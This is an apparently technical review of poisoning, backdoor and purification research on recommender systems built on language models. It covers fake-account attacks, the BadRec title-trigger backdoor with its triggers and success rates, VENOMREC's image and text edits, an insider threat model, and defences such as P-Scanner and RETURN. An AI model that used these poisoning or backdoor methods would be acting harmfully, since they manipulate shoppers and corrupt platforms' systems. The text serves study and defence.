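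Much simpler attacks came close to PUDA. DeepWordBug, which adds a typing error to the item's title (it turned "Eyebrow" into "Eyebrowh"), reached about 8 people on Amazon-Beauty without any fake accounts. With fake accounts that had random histories, it reached about 13, three or four fewer than PUDA. On Goodreads, inserting punctuation into titles did exactly as well as PUDA in the top 50, again without fake accounts. Chance could account for some of these small differences, even though the scores are averages of three runs.

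PUDA's NDCG@10 on Amazon-Beauty is 0.0408%, slightly higher than its H@10 of 0.0405%. If H@10 counts each user at most once, NDCG@10 cannot exceed it, so the paper may calculate one of them in an unusual way.

In further tests, other title attacks promoted their targets more when combined with PUDA's fake histories than with random histories or histories that simply pair the target with popular items. Promotion also increased as Zhao and colleagues raised the number of fake accounts from 0.5% to 2% of users. The substitute's recommendations matched the victim's better over the top 50 or 100 items than over the top 5. The attacker therefore learns roughly what the victim tends to recommend, but knows less reliably its first few choices, which are the ones most customers see.

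### Backdoors in item titles

The attacker in PUDA has to choose the targets before training. A backdoor lets the attacker choose them later, because it makes the model respond to a trigger, a string of characters that can be added to any title. Ning, Fan and Li (2025) built such an attack, BadRec, in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*.

The attacker adds the trigger to several titles and creates fake users whose next item is always one with a modified title. The users' earlier histories are random clicks or copies of other people's. Since the histories have nothing in common, the trigger is the only reliable clue to the right answer in these examples, and the model learns to follow it. In the paper's example, a seller gets a camera recommended by renaming it "Camera_5v".

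Ning and colleagues tested the attack on the hybrid recommender LLaRA, which picks one item from a list of candidates. Poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data. In each test, they added the trigger to the title of one randomly chosen candidate. The poisoned model picked that candidate in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, the type of trigger and its position in the title. A cleanly trained model picked it in at most 7% of cases, so the trigger had little or no effect without the poisoning.

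When no candidate carried the trigger, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean one, and often slightly more accurate, so an operator who monitors only ordinary accuracy would not notice the attack. The attack also worked on TALLRec, where the trigger changed the answer from "No" to "Yes". In that test, the researchers poisoned one of only 16 training examples, a much larger share than 1%.

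These success rates apply only once an item is on the candidate list. Many shops first select a few candidates with a simpler program, and the trigger does not help a marked product that this program leaves out. The attacker must also get the poisoned examples into the training data. Ning and colleagues suggest that an employee could do this and sell the trigger to merchants, or an outside firm could while training the model for a smaller company. An insider has better access than the attacker in PUDA and does not need 800 accounts.

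### Scanning titles for triggers

The same paper proposes P-Scanner, a language model that reads each item title and judges whether it contains text that does not belong. Items it flags are removed from the candidate list. The backdoor remains in the recommender, but removing these items keeps the trigger text from reaching it.

Ning and colleagues trained the scanner on Netflix titles, adding artificial triggers to some of them. The triggers were random tokens at first. A second language model then rewrote them as more natural words and phrases, and the researchers gradually increased the share of these harder examples. They rewarded the second model when the scanner misjudged one of its triggers and penalised it when the scanner was right, much as CheatAgent tunes its prefix. The second model learned to produce triggers that fooled the scanner, and the scanner then trained on those.

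The table gives the results for triggers placed at the end of the title. The character trigger was "U+0D2E", the word trigger was "Ethereal" and the sentence trigger was "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace". H@1 is the accuracy of the poisoned recommender when no trigger is present.

| Trigger and dataset | Attack success | Success with scanner | H@1 | H@1 with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, LastFM | 99.2% | 0% | 0.5041 | 0.4098 |
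| Characters, MovieLens-1M | 95.7% | 0% | 0.4737 | 0.4211 |
| Characters, Steam | 99.5% | 0% | 0.4390 | 0.4183 |
| Word, LastFM | 99.2% | 51.7% | 0.5082 | 0.4545 |
| Word, MovieLens-1M | 98.9% | 31.9% | 0.4737 | 0.4632 |
| Word, Steam | 99.6% | 25.0% | 0.4652 | 0.4278 |
| Sentence, LastFM | 100% | 8.2% | 0.5167 | 0.4508 |
| Sentence, MovieLens-1M | 97.8% | 8.5% | 0.4316 | 0.4000 |
| Sentence, Steam | 99.4% | 4.5% | 0.4300 | 0.4089 |

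The scanner reliably finds a code such as "U+0D2E", which no ordinary title contains. A single English word such as "Ethereal" is much harder to detect, because it could belong to the name of a song or game. When the word appeared at a random position instead of at the end, the attack still succeeded in 15% to 30% of cases.

Ning and colleagues write that the scanner leaves ordinary recommendations unchanged, but their figures contradict this. On LastFM with the character trigger, H@1 falls from 0.5041 to 0.4098. The scores imply a test group of about 122 users, of whom 61 got the right item first without the scanner and 50 with it. The scanner probably deleted some genuine items because their titles looked strange. Their summary score for defences also makes partial protection look better than it is:

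score = (fall in attack success − fall in H@1 + 1) / 2

The formula counts a rise as a fall of zero, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. For the word trigger on LastFM, the scanner scores 0.71 even though more than half of the attacks still succeed.

The alternatives did worse overall. Having a language model paraphrase every title destroyed most character triggers, but it also changed the genuine titles and reduced H@1 on LastFM to about 0.3. A general language model without the special training rejected so many titles that accuracy fell sharply. STRIP alters the user's history and treats a recommendation that stays the same as suspicious, because a triggered item does not depend on the history. It left ordinary accuracy nearly intact, but 37% to 85% of the attacks still succeeded.

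P-Scanner looks for text that interrupts a title, so it would probably catch "Eyebrowh" more easily than PUDA's fluent rewriting of the whole title. Neither paper tests P-Scanner against PUDA.

### Fewer accounts and better disguises

Opening accounts is a large part of the work of poisoning a recommender. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer accounts because it promotes a second item along with the target. The attacker chooses a bridge item that is easy to promote to the intended audience and puts it into the fake histories together with the target. If the recommender learns both that people want the bridge item and that it goes with the target, it starts recommending the target too.

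To find the bridge, the attacker tries one optimisation step for each candidate on a substitute recommender and picks the item that lowers the attack's loss most. The attacker then optimises the fake histories, giving equal weight to promoting the bridge and the target. On a dataset of Amazon books, ten fake accounts, or 0.1% of the users in the attacker's part of the data, put the target into the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience, while the best comparable attack reached nobody. The rounded scores suggest that the 1.14% was 12 people out of about 1,050.

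That experiment tested the attack on three conventional recommenders, so the result may not carry over to language models. Mao and colleagues point out that the bridge and the target appear together suspiciously often, so they propose a variant in which only some of the fake accounts contain both. The artificial link could also mislead a defence that counts how often people consume items together, if its counts include the fake accounts.

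Other attackers add text to make fake accounts convincing. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGAN, a system whose fake accounts leave both ratings and written reviews. RAGAN retrieves real reviews of products that look similar in photographs and received the same number of stars. It then uses three of them to prompt Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write a new review in a randomly chosen style, such as that of a customer who cares mainly about price.

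On Amazon's musical instruments dataset, with fake accounts amounting to 3% of users, RAGAN got the target into the top ten for 63% of users of a matrix-factorisation recommender, compared with 56% without the retrieved examples. The dataset has only 1,429 users and 900 items, so 3% is about 43 accounts, and a top ten covers more than 1% of the catalogue. The recommenders attacked were again not language models. The attack is relevant mainly because fluent fake reviews, which used to take effort, are now easy to produce.

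The third attack, *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), does target a recommender built on a language model: VIP5, a relative of P5 that is built on T5 and uses product photographs as well as text. If an attacker changes only the text or only the image, the model can still identify the product from the other, so VENOMREC changes both together. It averages the representations of best-selling products in the target's category, finds the words and image regions that most affect how the model combines text and image, and edits them in turn until the target's representation is close enough to that average.

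An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the users in Amazon's clothing data, about 39 people, got the target item into the top 20 recommendations for 72% of the other users. The next table breaks down this result.

| Attack on VIP5, clothing | Share of users with the target in their top 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Best text-only attack in the comparison | 5.7% |
| Best image-only attack in the comparison | 12.5% |
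| VENOMREC, fake interactions only | 26.7% |
| With image edits | 41.7% |
| With separate image and text edits | 56.2% |
| With coordinated edits | 71.7% |

Most of the attack's gain comes before the edits are coordinated. Fake interactions that place the target beside best-sellers already reach more than a quarter of users, and coordinating the edits adds about 15 percentage points over making them separately. H@5 for the users' own next items falls only from 0.1439 to 0.1402, so customers would hardly notice the drop in overall quality.

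This is a far larger effect than PUDA's, but the two attackers have different powers. Guan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which public models the victim uses to process text and images. Their method also edits the image model's numerical features directly, within a fixed limit. Someone uploading a photograph can only alter these features by changing the picture, and may not be able to reach the same values. VIP5's clean accuracy is also much higher than T5's on Amazon's beauty products, which may mean that VIP5 chooses from a shorter list, and that would make promotion easier too.

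### Defences during training

An operator can try to weaken poisoned examples before the model learns from them. One approach keeps every account but gives suspicious ones less weight:

L = Σᵤ wᵤ · Lᵤ

Lᵤ is the loss on user u's examples, and wᵤ is a number between 0 and 1. If the operator gave each of PUDA's 805 fake accounts a weight of 0.1, together they would count for about as much as 80 ordinary accounts. PUDA's results suggest that this would weaken the attack, since the attack promoted its targets less when it used fewer fake accounts. Lowering the weights would also reduce what the model learns from any real customers with unusual tastes whom the operator mistook for fakes.

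The defence then depends on recognising the fakes. PUDA builds histories that resemble the average customer's, so a detector that checks accounts one at a time may well miss them. They could be easier to find as a group, because real customers differ from the average in many directions, while PUDA pulls every fake history towards it. The rule for choosing the next item is also deterministic, so two fake accounts that start from the same popular item should end up with the same history unless the substitute's recommendations vary. An attacker could avoid exact copies by adding some randomness. Zhao and colleagues did not run a detector on their fake accounts.

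Another approach corrects the histories before training by removing or replacing items that do not fit. This works well for stray clicks in real users' histories, but less well for fake accounts, where the attacker chose all the items to go together. It is also riskier for unpopular products. When a product has had only five buyers, an operator has little basis for deciding whether the sixth is genuine.

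Adversarial training addresses a different problem. The operator searches for harmful changes to each training history and trains the model to give the right answer in spite of them:

minimise over θ: Σ max L(X + δ, Y; θ)

As in the description of CheatAgent, θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the inserted items and Y for the correct next item. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the operator has to solve for every example. At CheatAgent's 4.5 seconds per history, a single pass over the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M would take about seven and a half hours, and the operator would have to repeat the search as the model changed. A faster attack would shorten the search but prepare the model for weaker attacks.

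The method could make a recommender less sensitive to items inserted at inference time. It could backfire against fake accounts, because it assumes that Y is correct. In a fake account, Y may be the product that the attacker wants to promote. The operator would then train the model to recommend that product even when the history changes.

### Whether poisoning is practical

The RETURN paper leaves training-data poisoning out of its experiments partly because of the cost of retraining. TALLRec weakens that argument, and so does the recommender that PUDA attacks, which Zhao and colleagues trained with LoRA in only two passes over the data. A company can afford to repeat that regularly even if it could never afford to train the underlying language model from scratch.

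Operators also have reasons to retrain. A system like P5, which identifies products by number, has no training data on the numbers of products added later, so it cannot sensibly recommend them until it is retrained. A system that uses product titles can go longer without retraining because it can already interpret a new title.

Infrequent retraining does not protect against a backdoor, and it makes an existing one last longer. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and can then put the trigger on new products until the company retrains the model on clean data. In the backdoor paper, Ning, Fan and Li, who also wrote the RETURN paper, call such poisoning a significant security threat to language-model recommenders.

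The number of fake accounts needed is a better reason for doubt. On a platform with a million users, PUDA's 2% would mean 20,000 fake accounts, and its results on Amazon-Beauty suggest they would put the target in the top ten for about 300 more people. A seller could probably reach 300 people more cheaply with an advertisement. IndirectAD's 0.05% would mean 500 accounts, but Mao and colleagues caution that using fewer accounts does not get the attacker past registration checks, bot detection or a search for groups of linked accounts.

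Researchers can therefore afford to test attacks that poison a language-model recommender through outside accounts, but on PUDA's figures such an attack would be a poor investment for a seller. On VENOMREC's figures it would be a very good one, if attackers could achieve the same changes by uploading ordinary photographs. The cost of accounts hardly matters for an employee or contractor who can edit the training data directly, and the backdoor experiments suggest that corrupting 1% of the training examples may be enough.

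## Finding and replacing inserted items with co-occurrence data

An operator who cannot keep inserted items out of a history can still try to purify it before it goes into the prompt. RETURN does this by comparing the history with a reference database of other users' histories. Few people buy a tie between a skirt and a pair of heels, so a tie there may well have been inserted, and RETURN deletes it or replaces it with a more typical item. RETURN does not change the recommender, so an operator can add it to P5, TALLRec or any other system that takes a history as input.

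The formulas below come from the April 2025 version of the RETURN paper, with simplified notation. The clothing examples and the weaknesses derived from them are illustrations, not findings from the paper.

### Counting pairs at each distance

The simplest approach would be to count how many people have both of two items in their histories. Ning and colleagues object that this ignores timing. People often buy a phone case straight after a phone, but they rarely buy furniture straight after a phone, even if most of them buy both sooner or later. RETURN therefore keeps a separate table for each distance d:

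C_d(a, b) = number of times a and b appear d places apart in the same history

Adjacent items in a history are at distance 1. A history of phone, case and charger, in that order, adds 1 to three counts: phone and case at distance 1, case and charger at distance 1, and phone and charger at distance 2. Ning and colleagues treat the table of counts for each distance as a graph, with items as points and counts as labels on the lines between them. Purifying a history of ten items requires nine of these co-occurrence graphs, one for each distance from 1 to 9.

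The graphs record how far apart two items are but not which came first. A phone followed by a case and a case followed by a phone add to the same count, so RETURN uses only part of the timing information that motivates the separate graphs. Building the graphs requires only counting, so the operator can add new histories later by increasing the relevant counts, without training a model.

### Scoring the items in a history

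RETURN gives the item in position i of a history this score:

A_i = Σ C_d(i, j) / T_d(i), summed over all other positions j, with d = |i − j|

T_d(i) is the total of the item's counts at distance d over the whole catalogue, so each fraction is the share of those counts that come from the item in position j. An item's score is high if people usually consume it with the items in the history, and low if they don't. Ning and colleagues call A_i an occurrence probability, but it is a sum of shares and can exceed 1.

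Take the history skirt, tie, heels, and suppose the reference database contains these counts at distance 1:

| Item | Companions at distance 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Skirt | heels 6, blouse 2, tie 1, belt 1 | 10 |
| Tie | suit 16, shirt 2, skirt 1, heels 1 | 20 |
| Heels | skirt 6, bag 3, tie 1 | 10 |

At distance 2, skirt and heels occur together 4 times, out of a total of 8 for the skirt and 10 for the heels. The tie is next to both other items, while the skirt and heels are two places apart, so the scores are:

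- skirt: 1/10 + 4/8 = 0.6
- tie: 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1
- heels: 1/10 + 4/10 = 0.5

The tie has by far the lowest score. Most people who buy ties buy suits with them, and there is no suit in this history.

The tie also affects the scores of the genuine items. Without it, the skirt and heels would be neighbours, and each would score 6/10 = 0.6. The tie pushes them apart, so RETURN looks up the pair at distance 2, where it contributes 0.5 to the skirt's score and 0.4 to the heels' score. The difference is small here because people also buy skirts and heels two places apart. But if a pair occurs in the database only at distance 1, inserting one item between the two reduces the pair's contribution to zero.

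The formula checks only one distance for each pair of items, so a score of zero is weaker evidence than it may seem. Ning and colleagues interpret A_i = 0 as meaning that the item has never occurred together with anything else in the history, but two items with a hundred joint appearances at distance 1 and none at distance 2 count as unrelated if they are two places apart. Adding up the counts for nearby distances would make the scores less sensitive to exact spacing but would lose some timing information.

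An item's position in the history can also affect its score. In a history of ten, the other items are on average five places from the last item but less than three from the fifth. If related items tend to be close together, items at either end will score somewhat lower than those in the middle. This would help RETURN catch recently inserted items, since a click normally adds an item at the end. It would also make RETURN more likely to replace the person's latest genuine choice, which is often a good guide to what they want next.

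### Deleting some items and replacing others

RETURN treats the n items with the lowest scores as suspect, where n is a chosen number. It deletes those that score zero and replaces the other suspect items. Ning and colleagues avoid deleting every suspect item because a recommender has little information to use if few items remain. Deleting four items from a history of ten leaves six, some of which may still be inserted items.

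To replace the item in position i, RETURN scores every possible substitute c:

R(c) = Σ A_j · C_d(j, c) / T_d(j), summed over all other positions j, with d = |i − j|

The substitute c with the highest R(c) replaces the suspected item. The fraction is the share of items occurring at that distance from item j that are c, so R(c) is high for items that people often consume with the rest of the history. The weight A_j reduces the influence of other suspected items, and an item with a score of zero has none. If an attacker has inserted three items, each probably has a low score and so hardly affects what replaces the other two.

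In the example, the tie is next to the skirt, which has a weight of 0.6, and the heels, which have a weight of 0.5. The possible substitutes get these scores:

| Substitute | R(c) |
|---|---|
| Heels | 0.6 × 6/10 = 0.36 |
| Skirt | 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.30 |
| Bag | 0.5 × 3/10 = 0.15 |
| Blouse | 0.6 × 2/10 = 0.12 |
| Tie | 0.6 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.11 |
| Belt | 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.06 |

The formula as printed picks heels, so the purified history becomes skirt, heels, heels. Items that go well with the history are often already in it, so the formula would regularly produce duplicates. These could confuse a model trained on film ratings, where each film appears only once in a person's history. If the operator excludes items already in the history, the formula picks the bag instead, and the history becomes skirt, bag, heels. The software used in the experiments may do this, although the printed formula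 does not.

Replacement has another drawback. The item that best fits a history is also a good candidate for what the person will want next. If RETURN inserts a bag that the customer was about to buy, the history lists it as something she already has, and a model that has learned not to recommend items already in the history may leave it out. The experiments do not show how often this happens.

TALLRec lists likes and dislikes separately, but co-occurrence counts do not distinguish between them, since people also watch films they turn out to dislike. If RETURN replaces a film in the list of dislikes with one that fits the person's history, it may list a film the person would enjoy as one they disliked.

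### Voting over several purified histories

The operator does not know how many items an attacker has inserted, if any. Changing too few items leaves inserted ones in place, while changing too many removes genuine ones. RETURN therefore picks the number of items to change, n, at random, purifies the history and asks the model for recommendations. It does this ten times and combines the results by voting.

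Ning and colleagues draw n from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 0.5. If they round each draw to the nearest whole number, n is 3 or 4 about 84% of the time. That suits their experiments, in which the attacker usually inserts three items. They suggest an operator could raise the mean if most histories contained many inserted items.

Suppose the ten draws give n = 3 four times, n = 4 five times and n = 5 once. A film that the model recommends only when n is 3 or 4 gets nine votes, while one that it recommends only when n is 5 gets one vote. The vote thus favours recommendations that do not depend on the exact number of changes. Films that appear in the same lists tie, so an implementation also needs a tie-breaking rule, such as average rank.

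The ten runs differ only in n, because the scores and the substitutes stay the same. Two runs with the same n therefore produce the same history and, with beam search, the same recommendations. On average, ten draws from this distribution include only about three different values of n, so the operator could run the model once for each value and multiply that run's votes by the number of times the value was drawn. The small number of different values may also be why Ning and colleagues found that the number of runs made little difference to the results.

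### Why rare items get extreme scores

RETURN divides an item's counts by the item's total. This prevents items from scoring well just because they are popular, but makes the score unreliable for items with few counts.

Suppose the attacker inserts a belt instead of the tie, and the belt has only two companions on record at distance 1, a skirt and a pair of trousers. In the history skirt, belt, heels, the scores are:

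- skirt: 1/10 + 4/8 = 0.6
- belt: 1/2 + 0 = 0.5
- heels: 0 + 4/10 = 0.4

The belt has a high score because one customer once bought it next to a skirt. The heels now have the lowest score, even though they are a genuine purchase backed by much more evidence. If RETURN changes one item, it changes the heels and keeps the belt.

The same thing can happen with films. Suppose a popular film has 6,000 companions at distance 1, and 60 of them are another film that appeals to the same audience. If the two are neighbours in a history, the pair adds 60/6,000 = 0.01 to the popular film's score. An obscure film with ten recorded companions gets 0.1, ten times as much, if one of the ten happens to be its neighbour in the history.

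But rare items do not always benefit. An unrelated item has about the same expected score whether it is rare or popular, because that score depends only on how common the other items in the history are. Suppose the nine other films each account for 0.2% of all viewings. An unrelated film then has an expected score of 9 × 0.002 = 0.018. If it has thousands of companions at each distance, its actual score will be fairly close to that. If it has only ten at each distance, it will score zero about five times out of six and at least 0.1 the rest of the time. RETURN will usually delete it if it scores zero, but may well overlook it if it scores 0.1 or more. A rare film that the person really chose is also likely to score zero if the database is small, and newly released items are especially at risk.

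Dividing by the totals of both items reduces the problem. *SourceFlow* (2026), which describes a method for generating recommendations and not a defence, does this when it measures how closely two items are related:

w(a, b) = (users with both a and b) / √(users with a × users with b)

The next table applies the same kind of division to the distance counts in the clothing examples.

| History | Scores when dividing by the item's own total | Scores when dividing by both totals |
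|---|---|---|
| Skirt, tie, heels | 0.60, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.14, 0.52 |
| Skirt, belt, heels | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.22, 0.45 |

With this change, the inserted item has the lowest score in both histories. In the film example, if the neighbouring film also has 6,000 companions, the obscure film's chance match falls from 0.1 to about 0.004, while the well-supported pair stays at 0.01.

*SourceFlow* also discards pairs with too little evidence. If RETURN ignored pairs that occur only once, the tie and the belt would both score zero, and RETURN would delete them. But it would also delete many rare items that people chose themselves.

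When choosing substitutes, *SourceFlow* excludes everything already in the history. Applied to RETURN, this would prevent the duplicate heels but could make the mistake with the belt worse. When RETURN looks for a substitute for the heels in the history "skirt, belt, heels", the heels themselves score 0.6 × 4/8 = 0.30, while the trousers and the skirt each score 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. As long as no other item accounts for all of the skirt's remaining companions at distance 2, the printed formula puts the heels back and does no harm. A rule that excludes every item in the history would probably replace them with trousers. It would be better to exclude the other items in the history but keep the suspected item as a candidate for its own position. Under that rule, the tie would still lose to the bag, with a score of 0.11 against 0.15.

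### Looking up counts instead of adding text

Ning and colleagues present RETURN as a form of retrieval-augmented generation. The term usually refers to systems that search for relevant documents and add their text to the prompt. The search often uses a retriever, a trained model that turns the query and the documents into vectors and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

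Recommenders use retrieval to give the language model more information about items. According to Luo, Xu and colleagues in *RALLREC+*, existing systems retrieve items mainly by the meaning of their text. Given a tent, such a system is likely to find other tents, which may not help much if the customer already has one. *ItemRAG*, by Kim and colleagues, also uses co-purchase data, so it can find a sleeping bag. It adds the related items to the descriptions of the items in the customer's history and of the candidate items.

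RETURN needs no trained retriever. It represents an item as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the item's place, and multiplies a co-occurrence graph by that vector to get the item's row of counts. In practice, this amounts to a table lookup. Scoring a history of ten items takes 90 comparisons, far less work than running a language model.

RETURN adds no text to the prompt. The language model gets a user history in the usual format, with some items removed and some replaced, and no explanation of the changes. This is an advantage with P5, which Ning and colleagues trained on a fixed set of templates. One of the defences they compare with RETURN works more like ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, adding the histories of five randomly chosen users to the prompt. On MovieLens-1M, it made P5's recommendations under attack even worse, probably because P5 had not learned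 to use the extra histories.

A system like *ItemRAG* leaves an inserted item in the history and adds information about it. If the item is a tie, the system might add that people often buy ties with suits. A capable language model could infer from this that the tie does not belong with the skirt and heels, or it could start recommending suits. RETURN removes suspected insertions before the history reaches the model, so a tie it has removed cannot mislead the model. But the model also cannot correct RETURN's mistakes, such as removing the heels, even if it could have matched them with the skirt.

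The reference database can be built from the recommender's own training data, as Ning and colleagues do in their experiments. The co-occurrence counts can still help, because an item that distorts the model's recommendations may rarely appear with the user's other items in that data.

The problem with using the training data in this way is that, for P5, it normally contains the earlier part of each test user's history, without the inserted items. Unless the software leaves that user out when it builds the graphs, the user's own clean record supports the genuine items but not the inserted ones. Suppose only one listener in the database has played a certain song. All its counts come from that listener's history, and its two companions at distance 1 are the songs before and after it. If the attacker has not separated the song from these neighbours, they provide the maximum possible share of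 1 at that distance.

RETURN may therefore find inserted items more easily in these experiments than it would for a person who is not in the reference database. An operator with a clean copy of someone's history would hardly need co-occurrence counts, because comparing it with the current history would show which items were new. If an operator rebuilt the graphs after the attack, the counts would include the inserted items, making them harder to find.

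### Other ways to clean a history

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates defences against attacks from denoising, which removes clicks that do not reflect a person's taste. RETURN could belong to either group. Ning and colleagues describe the problem as harmful information "inserted by attackers" in the abstract of the first version, but as the user's "irrelevant historical interactions" in the later journal version. The broader wording suits the method better, because a co-occurrence count cannot show whether an unusual item came from an attacker, a misleading advertisement or a relative using the same account.

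Most of the closely related methods from 2025 and 2026 address denoising, and many try to resolve an ambiguity that also affects RETURN. Sun, Yang and colleagues, in *LLM4RSR* (2025), point out that two items may rarely occur together because they are unrelated, or because they are related but unpopular. They tested four recommenders designed to resist unreliable clicks, and all four were unsure about most training examples made up of items that rarely occur together.

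The size of the problem depends on the dataset. Dividing the totals in *LLM4RSR* gives about 293 ratings per film for MovieLens-1M, but only about 13 interactions per game for the Amazon video games dataset. An average game therefore has at most 26 neighbours at distance 1, in a catalogue of nearly 17,000 games. Most pairs of games that suit the same player will never be neighbours in the data, so a defence that relies on counts has much less data to use for games than for films.

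Sun and colleagues use a language model to check the training examples that an existing recommender is least certain about, which are those where its top prediction has the lowest probability. The language model gets descriptions of the items and selects the earlier items in the history that are relevant to the next one. If it finds any, the system removes the other earlier items. If it finds none, the system treats the next item as unreliable and tries replacing it with items that the recommender predicts. Finally, the recommender trains again on the corrected data.

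The language model's instructions still depend partly on co-occurrence. To get examples with known answers for improving these instructions, Sun and colleagues labelled items that often occurred together as relevant and items that never did as irrelevant. Human reviewers largely agreed with these labels. The system learns from these clear cases, then uses the items' meanings to decide the unclear ones.

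This procedure cannot directly replace RETURN because it evaluates each item by its relevance to the next item, which is unknown when the person asks for a recommendation. An operator could ask the language model whether each suspect item fits the rest of the history. That might keep the heels in the history in the belt example, since a language model can match heels with skirts regardless of how many customers bought both. But it might miss the belt, which also goes with a skirt.

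*Unleashing the Power of Large Language Model for Denoising Recommendation* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of evidence differently. Its system uses a user's items to find other users with similar preferences and passes this information to a language model. The model also considers what the items are, so it can keep an unusual item that may reflect a new interest. To limit the amount of data, the system keeps only some of the links between users and items. RETURN has no comparable way to recognise a new interest, so if someone who has always bought office clothes buys hiking boots, it will probably give the boots a low score.

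*Empowering Denoising Sequential Recommendation with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also adds information from item descriptions, because collaborative signals alone are unreliable for items with few interactions. An operator could do this even for P5, since the shop could check a suspect item against its product descriptions before deleting it.

*LISRec* (2025) describes a method that links related items within a single history and keeps only the largest connected group. If a history contained a skirt, a tie and heels, it would keep the skirt and heels if they were linked and the tie was not. This could work badly for someone with two separate interests. If a history contains six items of camping gear and four children's books, with no link between the groups, the method drops all four books. RETURN is more likely to keep them, because each book gets points from the other three.

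Another option is to train a model to recognise items that do not belong. Real histories have no labels showing which clicks are noise, so *Multi-Granularity Sequence Denoising with Weakly Supervised Signal for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) creates its own by inserting random items at random positions in real histories, dropping the oldest items to keep the length the same. The inserted items then serve as labelled examples of noise for training.

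Such a detector could learn patterns that no fixed formula captures, but training it on random items may not prepare it well to find the much more harmful ones that an attacker chooses. An operator could train it on CheatAgent's items instead, but generating them takes far longer and the detector might not recognise a different attack. RETURN avoids this choice because it does not learn from examples of attacks.

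None of these history checks would detect a misleading product description in the candidate list. *GuardAgent* (2026) addresses that problem with a language-model agent that examines item text for fluent promotional rewrites and hidden instructions, and updates its decision rules as attacks change. RETURN cannot detect such a rewrite, because changing a product's description does not change the record of who bought it.

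## How much accuracy purification restores

Ning and colleagues measured how much accuracy RETURN restores by training P5 and TALLRec on clean data, using the history-only form of CheatAgent to insert three items into test users' histories, and then purifying those histories. They tested P5 on three datasets and TALLRec on MovieLens-1M.

The scores below come from the preprint that Ning and colleagues posted on 3 April 2025. The abstract of the later journal version by Ning, Liu and Li gives no scores, so those in the full article may differ.

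### Measuring the recovery

The share of damage undone compares the accuracy still missing after purification with the accuracy that the attack removed:

share undone = 1 − (1 − P/C) / (1 − A/C) = (P − A) / (C − A)

The share of lost accuracy that a defence restores is (P − A)/(C − A), where C is the recommender's score on clean histories, A is its score under attack, and P is its score under attack with the defence in place. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbers, the attack removes 69.5% of the hits, and 34.6% are still missing after purification. Purification therefore restores 1 − 34.6/69.5, or about 0.50, of the lost accuracy.

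A share of 0 means the defence made no difference, and a share of 1 means full recovery. A negative share means the defence made the recommendations worse than the attack alone did. The formula printed in the RETURN paper has its sign reversed and would give −0.50 in this example, but the paper's tables show the positive value.

### RETURN against CheatAgent

The table gives H@5 for P5.

| Numbering and dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, then purified | Damage undone |
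|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, MovieLens-1M | 0.2116 | 0.0646 | 0.1384 | 50% |
| Sequential, LastFM | 0.0404 | 0.0138 | 0.0266 | 48% |
| Sequential, Taobao | 0.1420 | 0.0863 | 0.1124 | 47% |
| Random, MovieLens-1M | 0.1058 | 0.0421 | 0.0929 | 80% |
| Random, LastFM | 0.0128 | 0.0101 | 0.0138 | 133% |
| Random, Taobao | 0.1643 | 0.1012 | 0.1317 | 48% |

In four of the six tests, RETURN undoes about half of the damage. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbers, the scores correspond to 1,278 hits among 6,040 users before the attack, 390 under attack and 836 after purification. On Taobao with sequential numbers, the purified score is still about a fifth lower than the clean score, although Ning and colleagues write that it nearly reaches it.

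RETURN undoes similar shares of the damage to the top-ten results, at 49%, 40% and 47% for the three datasets with sequential numbers. On Taobao, it undoes 57% of the damage to NDCG@5 but only 47% of the damage to H@5, so it must place many of the correct items it restores near the top of the list.

On MovieLens-1M, RETURN undoes 80% of the damage when the films have random numbers, a much larger share than when the numbers are sequential. The co-occurrence counts do not depend on the numbering, so the difference must come from the films CheatAgent chose to insert or from the way P5 responds to the purified histories. Ning and colleagues do not explain it. Random numbering is still not the better choice for an operator, because only 561 users have a hit after purification, compared with 836 with sequential numbering.

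The 133% recovery on LastFM means very little because the attack removed only three hits. It reduced the number of users with a hit from 14 to 11, and purification raised that number to 15. One user more or fewer with a hit after purification would change the recovery by 33 percentage points.

The RETURN paper shows the AUC for TALLRec in a chart instead of a table, and Ning and colleagues describe the improvement as dramatic. In their CheatAgent paper, they explain a weakness in the test data. Preparing MovieLens-1M for TALLRec splits long histories into segments, which creates many supposed users whose histories differ by only one or two items. They prepared the RETURN data the same way. A test on 1,000 such histories, the number used in the CheatAgent paper, provides less evidence than a test on 1,000 unrelated people.

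### Seven other defences

Ning and colleagues compared RETURN with seven other defences that also leave the recommender unchanged. Most come from research on protecting chatbots against malicious prompts. The next table gives H@5 under attack for P5 with sequential numbers.

| Defence | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0646 | 0.0138 | 0.0863 |
| Perplexity filtering | 0.1303 | 0.0183 | 0.0935 |
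| Paraphrasing | 0.0627 | 0.0183 | 0.0811 |
| Retokenising | 0.0093 | 0.0046 | 0.0016 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.0624 | 0.0119 | 0.0867 |
| Five other users' histories in the prompt | 0.0546 | 0.0174 | 0.0557 |
| Random deletion | 0.0969 | 0.0220 | 0.0886 |
| Random deletion with voting | 0.0924 | 0.0220 | 0.0855 |
| RETURN | 0.1384 | 0.0266 | 0.1124 |

**Perplexity filtering** deletes the three items in the user's history that have the highest perplexity under a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in an item's name. A two-token name has a perplexity of 2 if each token has a probability of 0.5, and about 32 if the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. An item that does not fit the history should have a high perplexity if the model has learned which items belong together.

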